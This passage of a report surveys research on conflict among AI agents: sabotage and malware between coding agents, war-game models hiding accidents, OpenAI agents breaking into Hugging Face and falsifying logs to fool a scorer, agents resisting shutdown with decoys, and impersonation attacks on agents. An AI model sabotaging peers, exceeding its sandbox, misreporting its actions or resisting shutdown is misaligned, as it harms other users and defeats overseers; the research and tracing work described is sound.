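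Fear of retaliation gives an agent a reason not to defect, but fear of being copied does not, unless the agent cares what happens to the group. Retaliation can end when the offender stops, while imitation can continue among agents that have never dealt with the offender. A false report might even spread defection, because an agent that wrongly believes its peers are defecting could do the same without blaming anyone.

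Forgiveness does not reduce imitation of cheaters, but warnings can. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one honest agent had posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning.

### Harm between agents that serve different people

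In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different users but share a resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and the shared computing budget couldn't cover all the jobs. The agents could message each other and could cancel or shrink each other's jobs.

Agents using GPT and Qwen models interfered with other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged what counted as consent, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. Runs with interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. Some of these agents may have been setting priorities for the group, but the owner of a cancelled job could easily mistake the cancellation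 for an attack.

The Opus 5 agents showed restraint, but nothing suggests they held back for fear of retaliation. The experiment compares ways of organising agents and doesn't measure whether victims retaliate. Inactivity can also look like restraint. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when a single agent served all the users.

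In another setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or booking. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode another user's request, for example by removing an item that the user had asked for. Many requests failed because they arrived too late. The request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but it reached that agent's working text in time in only 47% to 67%. The disappointed user would misread the agent's intent, mistaking an unread message for a broken agreement.

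Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a check that blocked the final order until the agent had read all its messages. The request survived in 73% of these repeats with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% in repeats without the check. The users' requests in these tests left room for compromise. When Anthropic instead gave agents incompatible goals for the same software, the agents sabotaged each other's work.

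### How far do the results depend on the prompt?

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that cooperation rates can depend on details that researchers rarely report. They ran ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with four models, 30 times for each condition. Every agent received a persona, a short character description saying that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and only the layout of the persona varied. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a plain paragraph, but 23.0% of the time when the same content was a descriptive list.

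Ye and colleagues also varied the wording of the game and the format of the agents' memory, meaning the record of earlier rounds in the prompt. These are the largest differences in cooperation that each change produced between two agents of the same model:

| Model | Layout of the persona | Wording of the game | Format of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | 19.3 points | 6.2 points |
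| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 points | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 points | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 points | 8.8 points | 1.0 point |

The memory format had a statistically significant effect only for GPT-5.2, and the wording of the game had no significant effect for Gemini. An earlier paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that moral language in the rules tended to raise cooperation. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) ran games in five languages and found that the choice of language changed the payoffs. Huynh and colleagues found that constant defection was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese.

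Such differences can be larger when agents play each other. The change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four programmed opponents, but by 75 points between two GPT-5.2 agents. The effect was also larger between agents for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 29), but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Reciprocity itself may cause some of the growth. Three of the four programmed opponents ignored what the model did, so they behaved the same way when the model became slightly more aggressive. But two agents that respond to each other can turn one extra defection into several. If reciprocity does have this effect, a model that retaliates readily will also be more sensitive to a chance change in its prompt.

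Ye and colleagues conclude that the strength of a claim should match the range of prompts and models tested. One objection is that every research method is sensitive to its details. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this, and that work with language models needs its own. Another objection is that full checks cost too much. They answer that researchers can start with the details most likely to affect their claim, and that exploratory work needs fewer checks than policy advice.

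The remaining objection, that language models aren't people and so even stable results would reveal little about human society, matters less when the question is how competing AI agents themselves behave. Sensitivity to the prompt is then a finding about them. Two operators could give the same model the same goal in differently formatted prompts, and one agent might keep a truce while the other breaks it. The agent that kept the truce would have little reason to guess that formatting, such as a bulleted list, had caused the attack.

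## What do AI agents do when they come into open conflict?

AI agents whose orders conflict tend to sabotage each other first, and some make peace afterwards. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, agents running its Mythos 5 model ended 98% of their conflicts with a truce, although some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. With two older models, most conflicts ended by force or never ended. In a simulated nuclear crisis, language models playing national leaders never offered a concession or told the other side that an escalation had been an accident.

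### Three agents and one program

The repeated games offered agents only two moves, but in Anthropic's test they could choose their own methods. In every run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate computers. A fourth computer held a Python program, and each agent was told to rewrite it in a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. The agents had four hours and did not know about one another at the start. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. It designed the test after seeing similar behaviour among agents in real use.

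The orders were incompatible, because the program could not move to three languages at once. An agent that installed its Rust version would displace the TypeScript version just by doing its job. The TypeScript agent would be right that somebody had interfered with its work, but could easily be wrong about why. All the models quickly and mistakenly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose.

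The agents then began to protect their own work and attack everyone else's, using increasingly aggressive methods. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's processes, and released malware that copied itself.

Some agents disguised malicious code as another agent's, which works as a false flag when three agents share a server. One Opus 4.6 agent planned a different disguise. Its Rust program would identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's guard program would leave it alone. This doesn't shift blame to anyone, but it may keep the victim from noticing the attack.

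At least one agent recognised that its options were harmful. A Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues." It weighed that harm against an endless struggle that would leave the program unusable for everyone.

Agents have also fought without incompatible orders. In its safety documentation for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a faulty set-up that put several agents working on maths problems into the same folder, where they had to share files and a limit on requests. Nobody had told them to compete, but many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for instance by launching decoys. Anthropic had observed this only once.

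### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs of its experiment into four outcomes. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

The percentages for force below come from *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells automated checks of AI-written code. They are less certain than the other results, which are Anthropic's own, but they fit Anthropic's summary that most runs with these two models ended by force or never settled.

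| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 61% by force, many never settled |
| Opus 4.6 | 60% by force, many never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force first and a truce later |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, some after a lockout |

For Mythos 5, 98% means that only two or three of 120 runs ended any other way. But this figure reflects only how runs ended, not what the agents did earlier. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. These runs count the same as those in which the agents settled everything by message before doing any damage. The 98% is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 agents can end a conflict, but weak evidence that they hold back from starting one.

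Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at carrying out tasks is separate from its willingness to cooperate, and that more capable models can use force sooner. Hyrax writes that the Mythos models "typically attacked first and cleaned up afterward," a stronger claim than Anthropic's, which is that they often did.

Fear of retaliation probably did not lead to the truces that followed a lockout. An agent that has lost its access can no longer hurt the winner, so a winner that cared only about its own task could have kept the others locked out. Restoring the others' access looks more like restraint on principle, or an attempt to do what the humans in charge would want.

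### How the agents made peace

Truces became possible when agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. The agents left each other notes in the shared code. In many of the successful runs, they apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent had hidden an attack program that ran in the background. It later wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and added, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

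An agent had good reason to believe such an explanation, because its own orders also named a language and it could suppose that the others had been given the same kind of order with a different one. The clean-up also made the apology more credible. The Saxon soldier who apologised for the Prussian guns could not stop them from firing again, but an agent could remove its sabotage and let the others check. The check isn't conclusive, though, because the agent may have hidden another program.

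In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by comparing how well the program performed in each language, and the losing agents left the winner's version in place. The agent working in Rust had proposed an objective test partly because it expected to win. It described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that favoured Rust.

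A contest can appeal even to an agent that cares only about its own task. If it values success at 1, a fair contest among three agents gives it one chance in three, worth 0.33. A fight between equals gives it the same chance but also does damage, so the contest is better. Now suppose one agent is fast enough to have a 60% chance of locking out the others. Fighting is worth 0.6 to it, minus the damage, so it prefers a fair contest only if the damage would exceed 0.27. The better an agent is at attacking, the less it gains by choosing a fair contest over a fight. The Rust agent made a contest more attractive to itself by proposing a test it was likely to win.

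The losers of the contest also gave up what their users had asked for, under a rule the agents had made among themselves. Anthropic sees a conflict here between letting agents act independently and keeping them under human control. Asking a human first would avoid the problem, but the work would have to wait for an answer.

Anthropic suspects that considering how others see the situation and will react, and judging when to stop and defer to a human, helped the agents make peace. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals and kept escalating, citing their instructions as the reason.

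### Would rival companies' agents make the same truces?

A truce required all three agents to agree. Copies of one model tend to make similar decisions, so a Mythos 5 agent inclined to make peace was likely to face two others with the same inclination. A single agent that never gives up would prevent a truce, however willing the other two were. The 98% figure therefore can't be applied to a Mythos 5 agent facing another company's models.

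Such mixed groups are hard to test. In an essay on interactions between AI agents, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that no framework requires or enables AI laboratories to examine how their agents behave together. It recommends secure, neutral test environments where models from different providers can interact.

The experiment also covered only one kind of task. The agents shared a server on which any of them could lock out the rest. They could reasonably suppose that one organisation owned the program and employed them all, so it made sense to ask a human to decide. The owners of Alder and Birch have no common manager, so their agents would have no one to ask whose decision both sides had reason to obey.

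The agents also had no lasting relationship. They could retaliate many times during the four-hour episode, and the older models did so without restoring peace. Once it ended, agents that had won by force never had to work with their victims again, and no truce was tested any further.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

SIPRI describes how AI agents working for rival states, which answer to no common authority, might drift into conflict. One state's attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through more often, while the other's defending agent learns that striking back protects a network better than passive defence does. Each then gives the other a reason to become more aggressive. This scenario is hypothetical, and the experimental evidence on conflict between states comes from war games.

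In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found sudden, hard-to-predict jumps in escalation, most of all with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and much less with Claude 2.0. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose the most severe actions considerably more often than the other models. These results are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced all of those tested.

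*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

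| Model | Moves that matched its announcement | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 14%, always by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 7%, by choice |

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear strike, the other side reduced its aggression in only 4 of 28 cases (14%, though Payne elsewhere gives 18%). Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of all moves.

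### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, which included merely announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game could replace it with an action one to three steps further up the scale. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The model that chose the original action was told that the change was unintended, but its opponent saw only the more severe action.

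Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The side that Payne cast as the aggressor had 34 of them because it took nuclear-level actions more often.

Two accidents led to all-out nuclear war. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident escalated them to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. In another, it chose a final warning, one step below all-out war, and an accident escalated that to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

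The game prompted models to consider telling the other side about their accidents, and they could have done so in a public statement, but none did. Some looked for an advantage instead. After one accident, a Gemini agent reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use this impression to secure its territorial gains. A Claude agent thought its accident might serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

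Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that Claude's announcements were unreliable and that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini attributed Claude's behaviour to a wish not to look weak. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

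Suspecting Claude was reasonable, however. In the middle range of the scale, where nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes begin, 70% of Claude's actions were more severe than it had announced. Accidents affected at most 15% of nuclear-level actions, so they could explain no more than about one in five of those jumps. An opponent that always assumed intent would usually have been right. GPT-5.2 went well beyond its announcements in only about 10% of its moves, so its sudden jumps were much more likely than Claude's to be accidents. An admission of an accident would also have been easier to believe from GPT-5.2, had it made one.

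The game's design also encouraged suspicion. Models saw a record of the opponent's announcements and actions over the last five turns. If a nuclear-level action went far beyond what the opponent had announced, even by accident, it also went on a separate list headed "significant past deceptions" and could influence decisions for ten turns or more. A model that called an accident a deception may just have been repeating the label in its prompt.

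### What deadlines did to restraint

GPT-5.2 showed the most restraint, but only in games without a deadline. It lost all four of these games against other models, because they learned that it rarely retaliated in kind, so they took its territory. In eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six. On the last turn of one of these games, when it was behind, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover."

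This fits the theory of repeated games, in which a known last round removes the fear of later punishment. Even the games without a deadline had a 40-turn limit, which the models knew about. On turn 40 of one such game, Claude announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, then threatened to destroy the enemy's cities.

But the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In some of the games with deadlines, the models were told that defeat would mean the destruction of their state, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in world power. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

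Two copies of GPT-5.2 showed restraint for the longest. For 40 turns, neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. Any accident would have pushed a state beyond that level, so none occurred, and the game didn't test whether their restraint would survive one. Identical models evidently don't always show restraint with each other. A game between two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

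### Can a war game predict real conduct?

The main reason for doubt is the scoring. Payne compares the game to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because both sides move at once, but unlike in that game, one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss. Although fighting wore down both sides' forces, the winner was whoever held more territory, so two states that both held back scored no better than two that fought to a draw. They had very little to gain from reciprocity, so its absence is weak evidence of how agents would behave where both could benefit from peace.

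The rules also rewarded escalation. The more aggressive side gained territory, so a concession could only help the opponent. A state could even win after launching an all-out nuclear attack, if the other side did not launch one on the same turn. Deaths did not count towards the result. A model's free use of nuclear weapons may therefore have been good play under these rules, and weak evidence of what the model would advise a real government.

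The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the alliance scenario, backing down would make allies defect. In another, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. The models took such cues seriously in their reasoning. A Claude agent wrote, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now."

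Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, and that three models given the same material behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the instructions did not determine every move, but it doesn't show that the models would have escalated without them. Changing only the layout of a prompt could affect how agents played the repeated games, and Payne's scenarios changed much more than layout.

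The sample is also small. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are enough to show broad patterns but not to establish all of the findings with statistical confidence. He also notes that newer models may behave differently. Some of the most striking results, such as the two accidental nuclear wars and the single long peace, rest on very few cases.

Of the war game's findings, the one about intent has the best support from outside evidence. Anthropic's agents were rewriting software, and their orders mentioned neither an enemy leader nor national survival, but they also began by assuming that interference was deliberate. Unlike Payne's models, many of them then apologised and explained themselves. Payne's models were older and had a rival to defeat, and either difference could explain their silence. Running the crisis game again with Mythos 5, or giving the software task to agents that gain when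 the others fail, would help separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear how much better people would have behaved, because Payne's game had no human players. He cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. But that comparison used earlier models, and the experts were also only playing a game. Real leaders have avoided nuclear war in every crisis since 1945, but Payne points out that this record is short and may be partly due to luck.

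## Can AI agents tell who harmed them?

An AI agent can usually only partly identify who harmed it. The other agent's writing or browsing can reveal which model it runs on, but many operators use the same model, and the victim rarely has the records that show which operator was responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, nine days passed before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI.

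### Four questions in one

Establishing who was behind an agent's attack means finding out which running copy acted, which model it was, who operated it, and whether the operator intended the attack. A mistake about any of the first three is misattribution, and a mistake about the operator's intent is misread intent.

Suppose fake orders flood Birch's website. Birch correctly traces them to one program on one rented server. The program identifies itself as a GPT model, and Birch believes this until a better test shows that the program runs on Llama. Birch knows that Alder uses Llama and blames Alder, but Cedar uses Llama too. The hosting company eventually tells Birch that Cedar rented the server, and Birch concludes that Cedar ordered an attack. In fact, Cedar had asked its agent to find out how many chairs Birch had in stock, and the agent did this by ordering chairs until the site accepted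 no more.

### Recognising the model

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), an AI "detective" chatted with agents built on six different models. A classifier trained on style and wording identified the right model 98% of the time from a few turns of ordinary conversation.

It is harder to tell whether two conversations come from the same agent, which White and colleagues define as the same model with the same hidden instructions. When their program compared one matching pair of conversations with one mismatched pair, it scored the matching pair higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 conversations from each agent, the figure rose to 94%. This method could link a series of scams to one source, but it can't distinguish two copies of a model running with the same instructions, because this definition counts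 them as one agent.

Models can also be identified by how they browse. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise 14 models from their clicks, scrolls and pauses on Wikipedia and Amazon. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, ranged from 45% for the least recognisable model to 96% for the most, while guessing would score about 7%. But the classifier did little better than guessing when the same models used different software to control the browser. Training it on both kinds of software raised the score to between 74% and 81%.

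The classifier was also poor at recognising models that were missing from its training data. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the training data included it, but when the data left it out, the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks. If a classifier must choose from a list, the blame for what an unlisted model did will fall on one of the listed models.

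Operators can also disguise a model. *AgentTrace* (2026) has open models such as Llama 3 pose as GPT-4o, which defeats tests based on the text alone. The paper instead looks for traces of the real model in how the agent uses its tools.

### Why style is weak evidence of which copy acted

In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate working version of the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

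Suppose one of those 30 agents later damages a shared project and leaves behind a branch with that name. An investigator who has seen a suspect use the name has only weak evidence of guilt, because 17 other agents would have chosen it too. The chance that this suspect is guilty rises only from 1 in 30 (3.3%) to 1 in 18 (5.6%). If every agent had picked a different name, the same clue would have identified the culprit.

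Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers. Agents can also copy each other's style on purpose. In the fight over the shared program, some disguised malicious code as a rival's.

Technical details can also fail to identify which agent acted. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents from the same release. They share a version tag and a weights hash, a short code computed from the model's parameters, so neither can distinguish one agent from the other.

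### From the model to the operator

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that an operator is hard to identify because the victim and the company hosting the model (the vendor) each have only part of the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did. The vendor sees every request to the model and the account behind it, but not the agent's actions in the outside world. A victim who identifies the model may learn which vendor to ask, but that doesn't show the vendor which of its many customers to look for. If the operator runs the model on its own computers, there is no vendor to ask.

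Resold access adds a step to tracing. If Cedar buys from a reseller that serves a thousand customers through one account, the vendor's log shows only the reseller's account. Tracing the activity to Cedar depends on what records the reseller keeps.

Delegation also makes it hard to tell who is to blame. Suppose Alder's agent hires a price-research service, the service's agent starts five helpers, and one of them overloads Birch's site. The account in the vendor's log belongs to the research service. To decide whether the service or Alder is at fault, Birch would need to know what each agent in the chain told the next one to do.

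New identities are also easy to create. Blocking an attacker's account does little good if it can open another in seconds, and a record of its past offences is useless once it has abandoned its old name.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a later review of their records, about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

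Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described an attack by an autonomous agent system working from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company used its own AI agents to investigate. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. Commercial models had refused the job because the records contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The agents established in detail what had happened, but at the time of the disclosure the company still did not know which model had attacked it, or whose model it was.

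OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged strange activity in OpenAI's own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The two companies now realized they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

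By then Hugging Face had gone to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

The agents had also worked partly from a program that an uninvolved customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later revised its account to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal itself. A victim that retaliated against the computers attacking it would have hit Modal's customer.

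Most of the attack came from an unreleased research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Identifying the individual copies was harder. In the preceding weeks, many of OpenAI's agents had shared one credential for an internal service, so a login there did not identify the agent. On the message board, agents chose their own names, sometimes after their tasks. METR's investigators first thought PHASEONE was a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

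### Did OpenAI intend it?

An agent can deliberately do something its operator did not intend. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve their tests. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group cheat and were inclined to help their peers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers.

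Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said of OpenAI, "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". The intruder's behaviour had given a hint of this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, said the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a human attacker could sell. That fits an agent looking for help with a cybersecurity test, but an intelligence service might have browsed the same datasets.

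"Unintended" also covers a wide range of conduct. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a compromised system failed in early July, the company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hugging Face could reasonably treat this differently from both an attack OpenAI had ordered and an unforeseeable accident.

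Most of the evidence about OpenAI's intentions comes from OpenAI. The company gave three outside investigators six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. Such access is unusual, and rivals that dislike each other would be much less likely to grant it. The victim would then have to rely on the other side's account.

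### When someone else gives the order

An outsider can also take control of an agent, which makes its operator look guilty. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts and a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways, and a list of banned members. Ash refused to follow the new rules about half the time, but always complied eventually after he reworded them. It removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Someone could have correctly traced these acts to Ash, its model and its owner without identifying the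 researcher who gave the order.

Another researcher changed her display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In their existing channel, Ash noticed the trick because her account number had not changed. In a new private channel, however, it accepted the name and obeyed orders to delete its own memory files and hand over administrative access. Under the same false name, a researcher later told Ash that a named person was threatening its owner, and Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its contact list. An impersonator can therefore get an agent to spread a false accusation when no attack has occurred.

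Two other agents rejected a similar deception, but their reasoning was poor. A researcher wrote to them claiming to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his chat account. They checked by messaging that account, and their owner replied that he still controlled it, but an impostor would have said the same. Shapira and colleagues add that the agents took each other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same account. These are individual cases and don't show how often such tricks succeed.

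### Can agents learn which source is lying?

An agent with no direct evidence of an attack may still hear about it from others, so it matters whether the agent can spot a liar. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not observe. The agent relied on four scripted "scouts" whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

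Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules. The first averaged every scout's reports, and the second discarded the lying scout's reports as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the lying scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

The test was easier than most real disputes in two ways. First, the liar kept the same name throughout, so an agent that had caught it once knew whom to distrust. A real liar could come back under a new name. Second, there was only one liar. If two worked together, a rule that excludes anyone whom two others contradict could exclude an honest source.

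Scepticism can also do harm when one honest source knows something the others don't. In a separate test, Anthropic divided the facts among four agents so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If three of Birch's agents had seen evidence against Alder and a fourth knew that Cedar had rented the server, most of these models would probably have blamed Alder.

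### What identities, logs, registries and markings can prove

Engineers have proposed several ways to make agents easier to trace. The *International AI Safety Report* is cautious about them. Its November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), judged that work on agent identities and auditable logs was still at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether it would prove practical at scale. Here is what four kinds of remedy could establish if they worked as intended:

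| Remedy | Running copy | Model | Operator | Operator's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Yes, if each copy has its own key | Only if the issuer vouches for it | Only with a registry | No |
| Action log | Yes, if it records each copy separately | Yes, if recorded | Yes, if recorded | Partly, if it includes the instructions |
| Registry | No | Only if registered | Yes | No |
| Tracing mark | The session with the vendor | Yes, from the vendor's records | The vendor's account holder | No |

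A signed identity relies on a secret key, and a valid signature shows that the sender held it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours identifiers that agents can generate cryptographically, because these are unique even without a central authority to issue them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart.

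Anyone who steals an agent's signing key can sign messages as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes how the security firm Wiz gained access to about 1.5 million exposed login tokens on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Anyone holding a token could have acted as the agent it belonged to. An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal its key, because the agent signs the harmful messages itself.

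Permanent identities also reduce privacy. If Alder's purchasing agent carries the same identifier everywhere, the sites it visits can compare records and work out what Alder is buying and from whom. A different identifier for each site would prevent this, but then Birch couldn't find out that a visiting agent had attacked other shops.

Action logs can show the order of events. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording each agent's actions and the messages that pass work between agents, which would help with long chains of delegation. But agents can falsify these records, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. In at least 96 of the transcripts that METR examined, about 7%, agents had made the record show one command while another ran. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the cases METR found were small trials, though METR could not rule out that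 it had missed better ones. A log is therefore stronger evidence if the agent can't change it, and stronger still if the operator can't either. Detailed logs also contain customers' data and business secrets, which an investigator or a thief could read.

A registry would link an agent's identifier to a responsible person or company. It would help Birch only with agents whose operators had registered honestly, and an attacker could use a front company or a stolen registration. It would also create a list of who runs each agent, which would be valuable to spies and competitors. Keeping the names sealed until an authorised body asks for one would reduce that risk.

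Chocron and colleagues propose tracing agents without registering everyone. An authorised investigator places a distinctive marking where the suspect agent will read it, such as an unusual reference number in an email. The investigator then gives the vendor the marking and the approximate time. The vendor searches its logs for a session that contains the marking and finds the account. (Watermarks in a model's output can at best identify the model, because every customer's text carries the same mark.)

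An operator who wants to hide can have software reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys a reference number. Against such operators, the investigator uses a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and the topic of the call. In these tests the investigator planted five features, and a session counted as a match if the vendor found at least three of them in a conversation, or four elsewhere:

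| What the agent reads | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at such features | Unmarked sessions that match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

A low rate of chance matches can still produce many innocent suspects. Suppose 1,000 conversations were under way at the time, and one of them was the attacker's. At a rate of 1.5%, about 15 innocent conversations would also match, so each match would have only about a 6% chance of being the attacker's. With nine planted features and a stricter threshold, chance matches fell to 0.2%, or about two innocent conversations in 1,000, but the vendor found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat a match as a lead for investigators.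 A second marking with different features should clear most of the innocent conversations.

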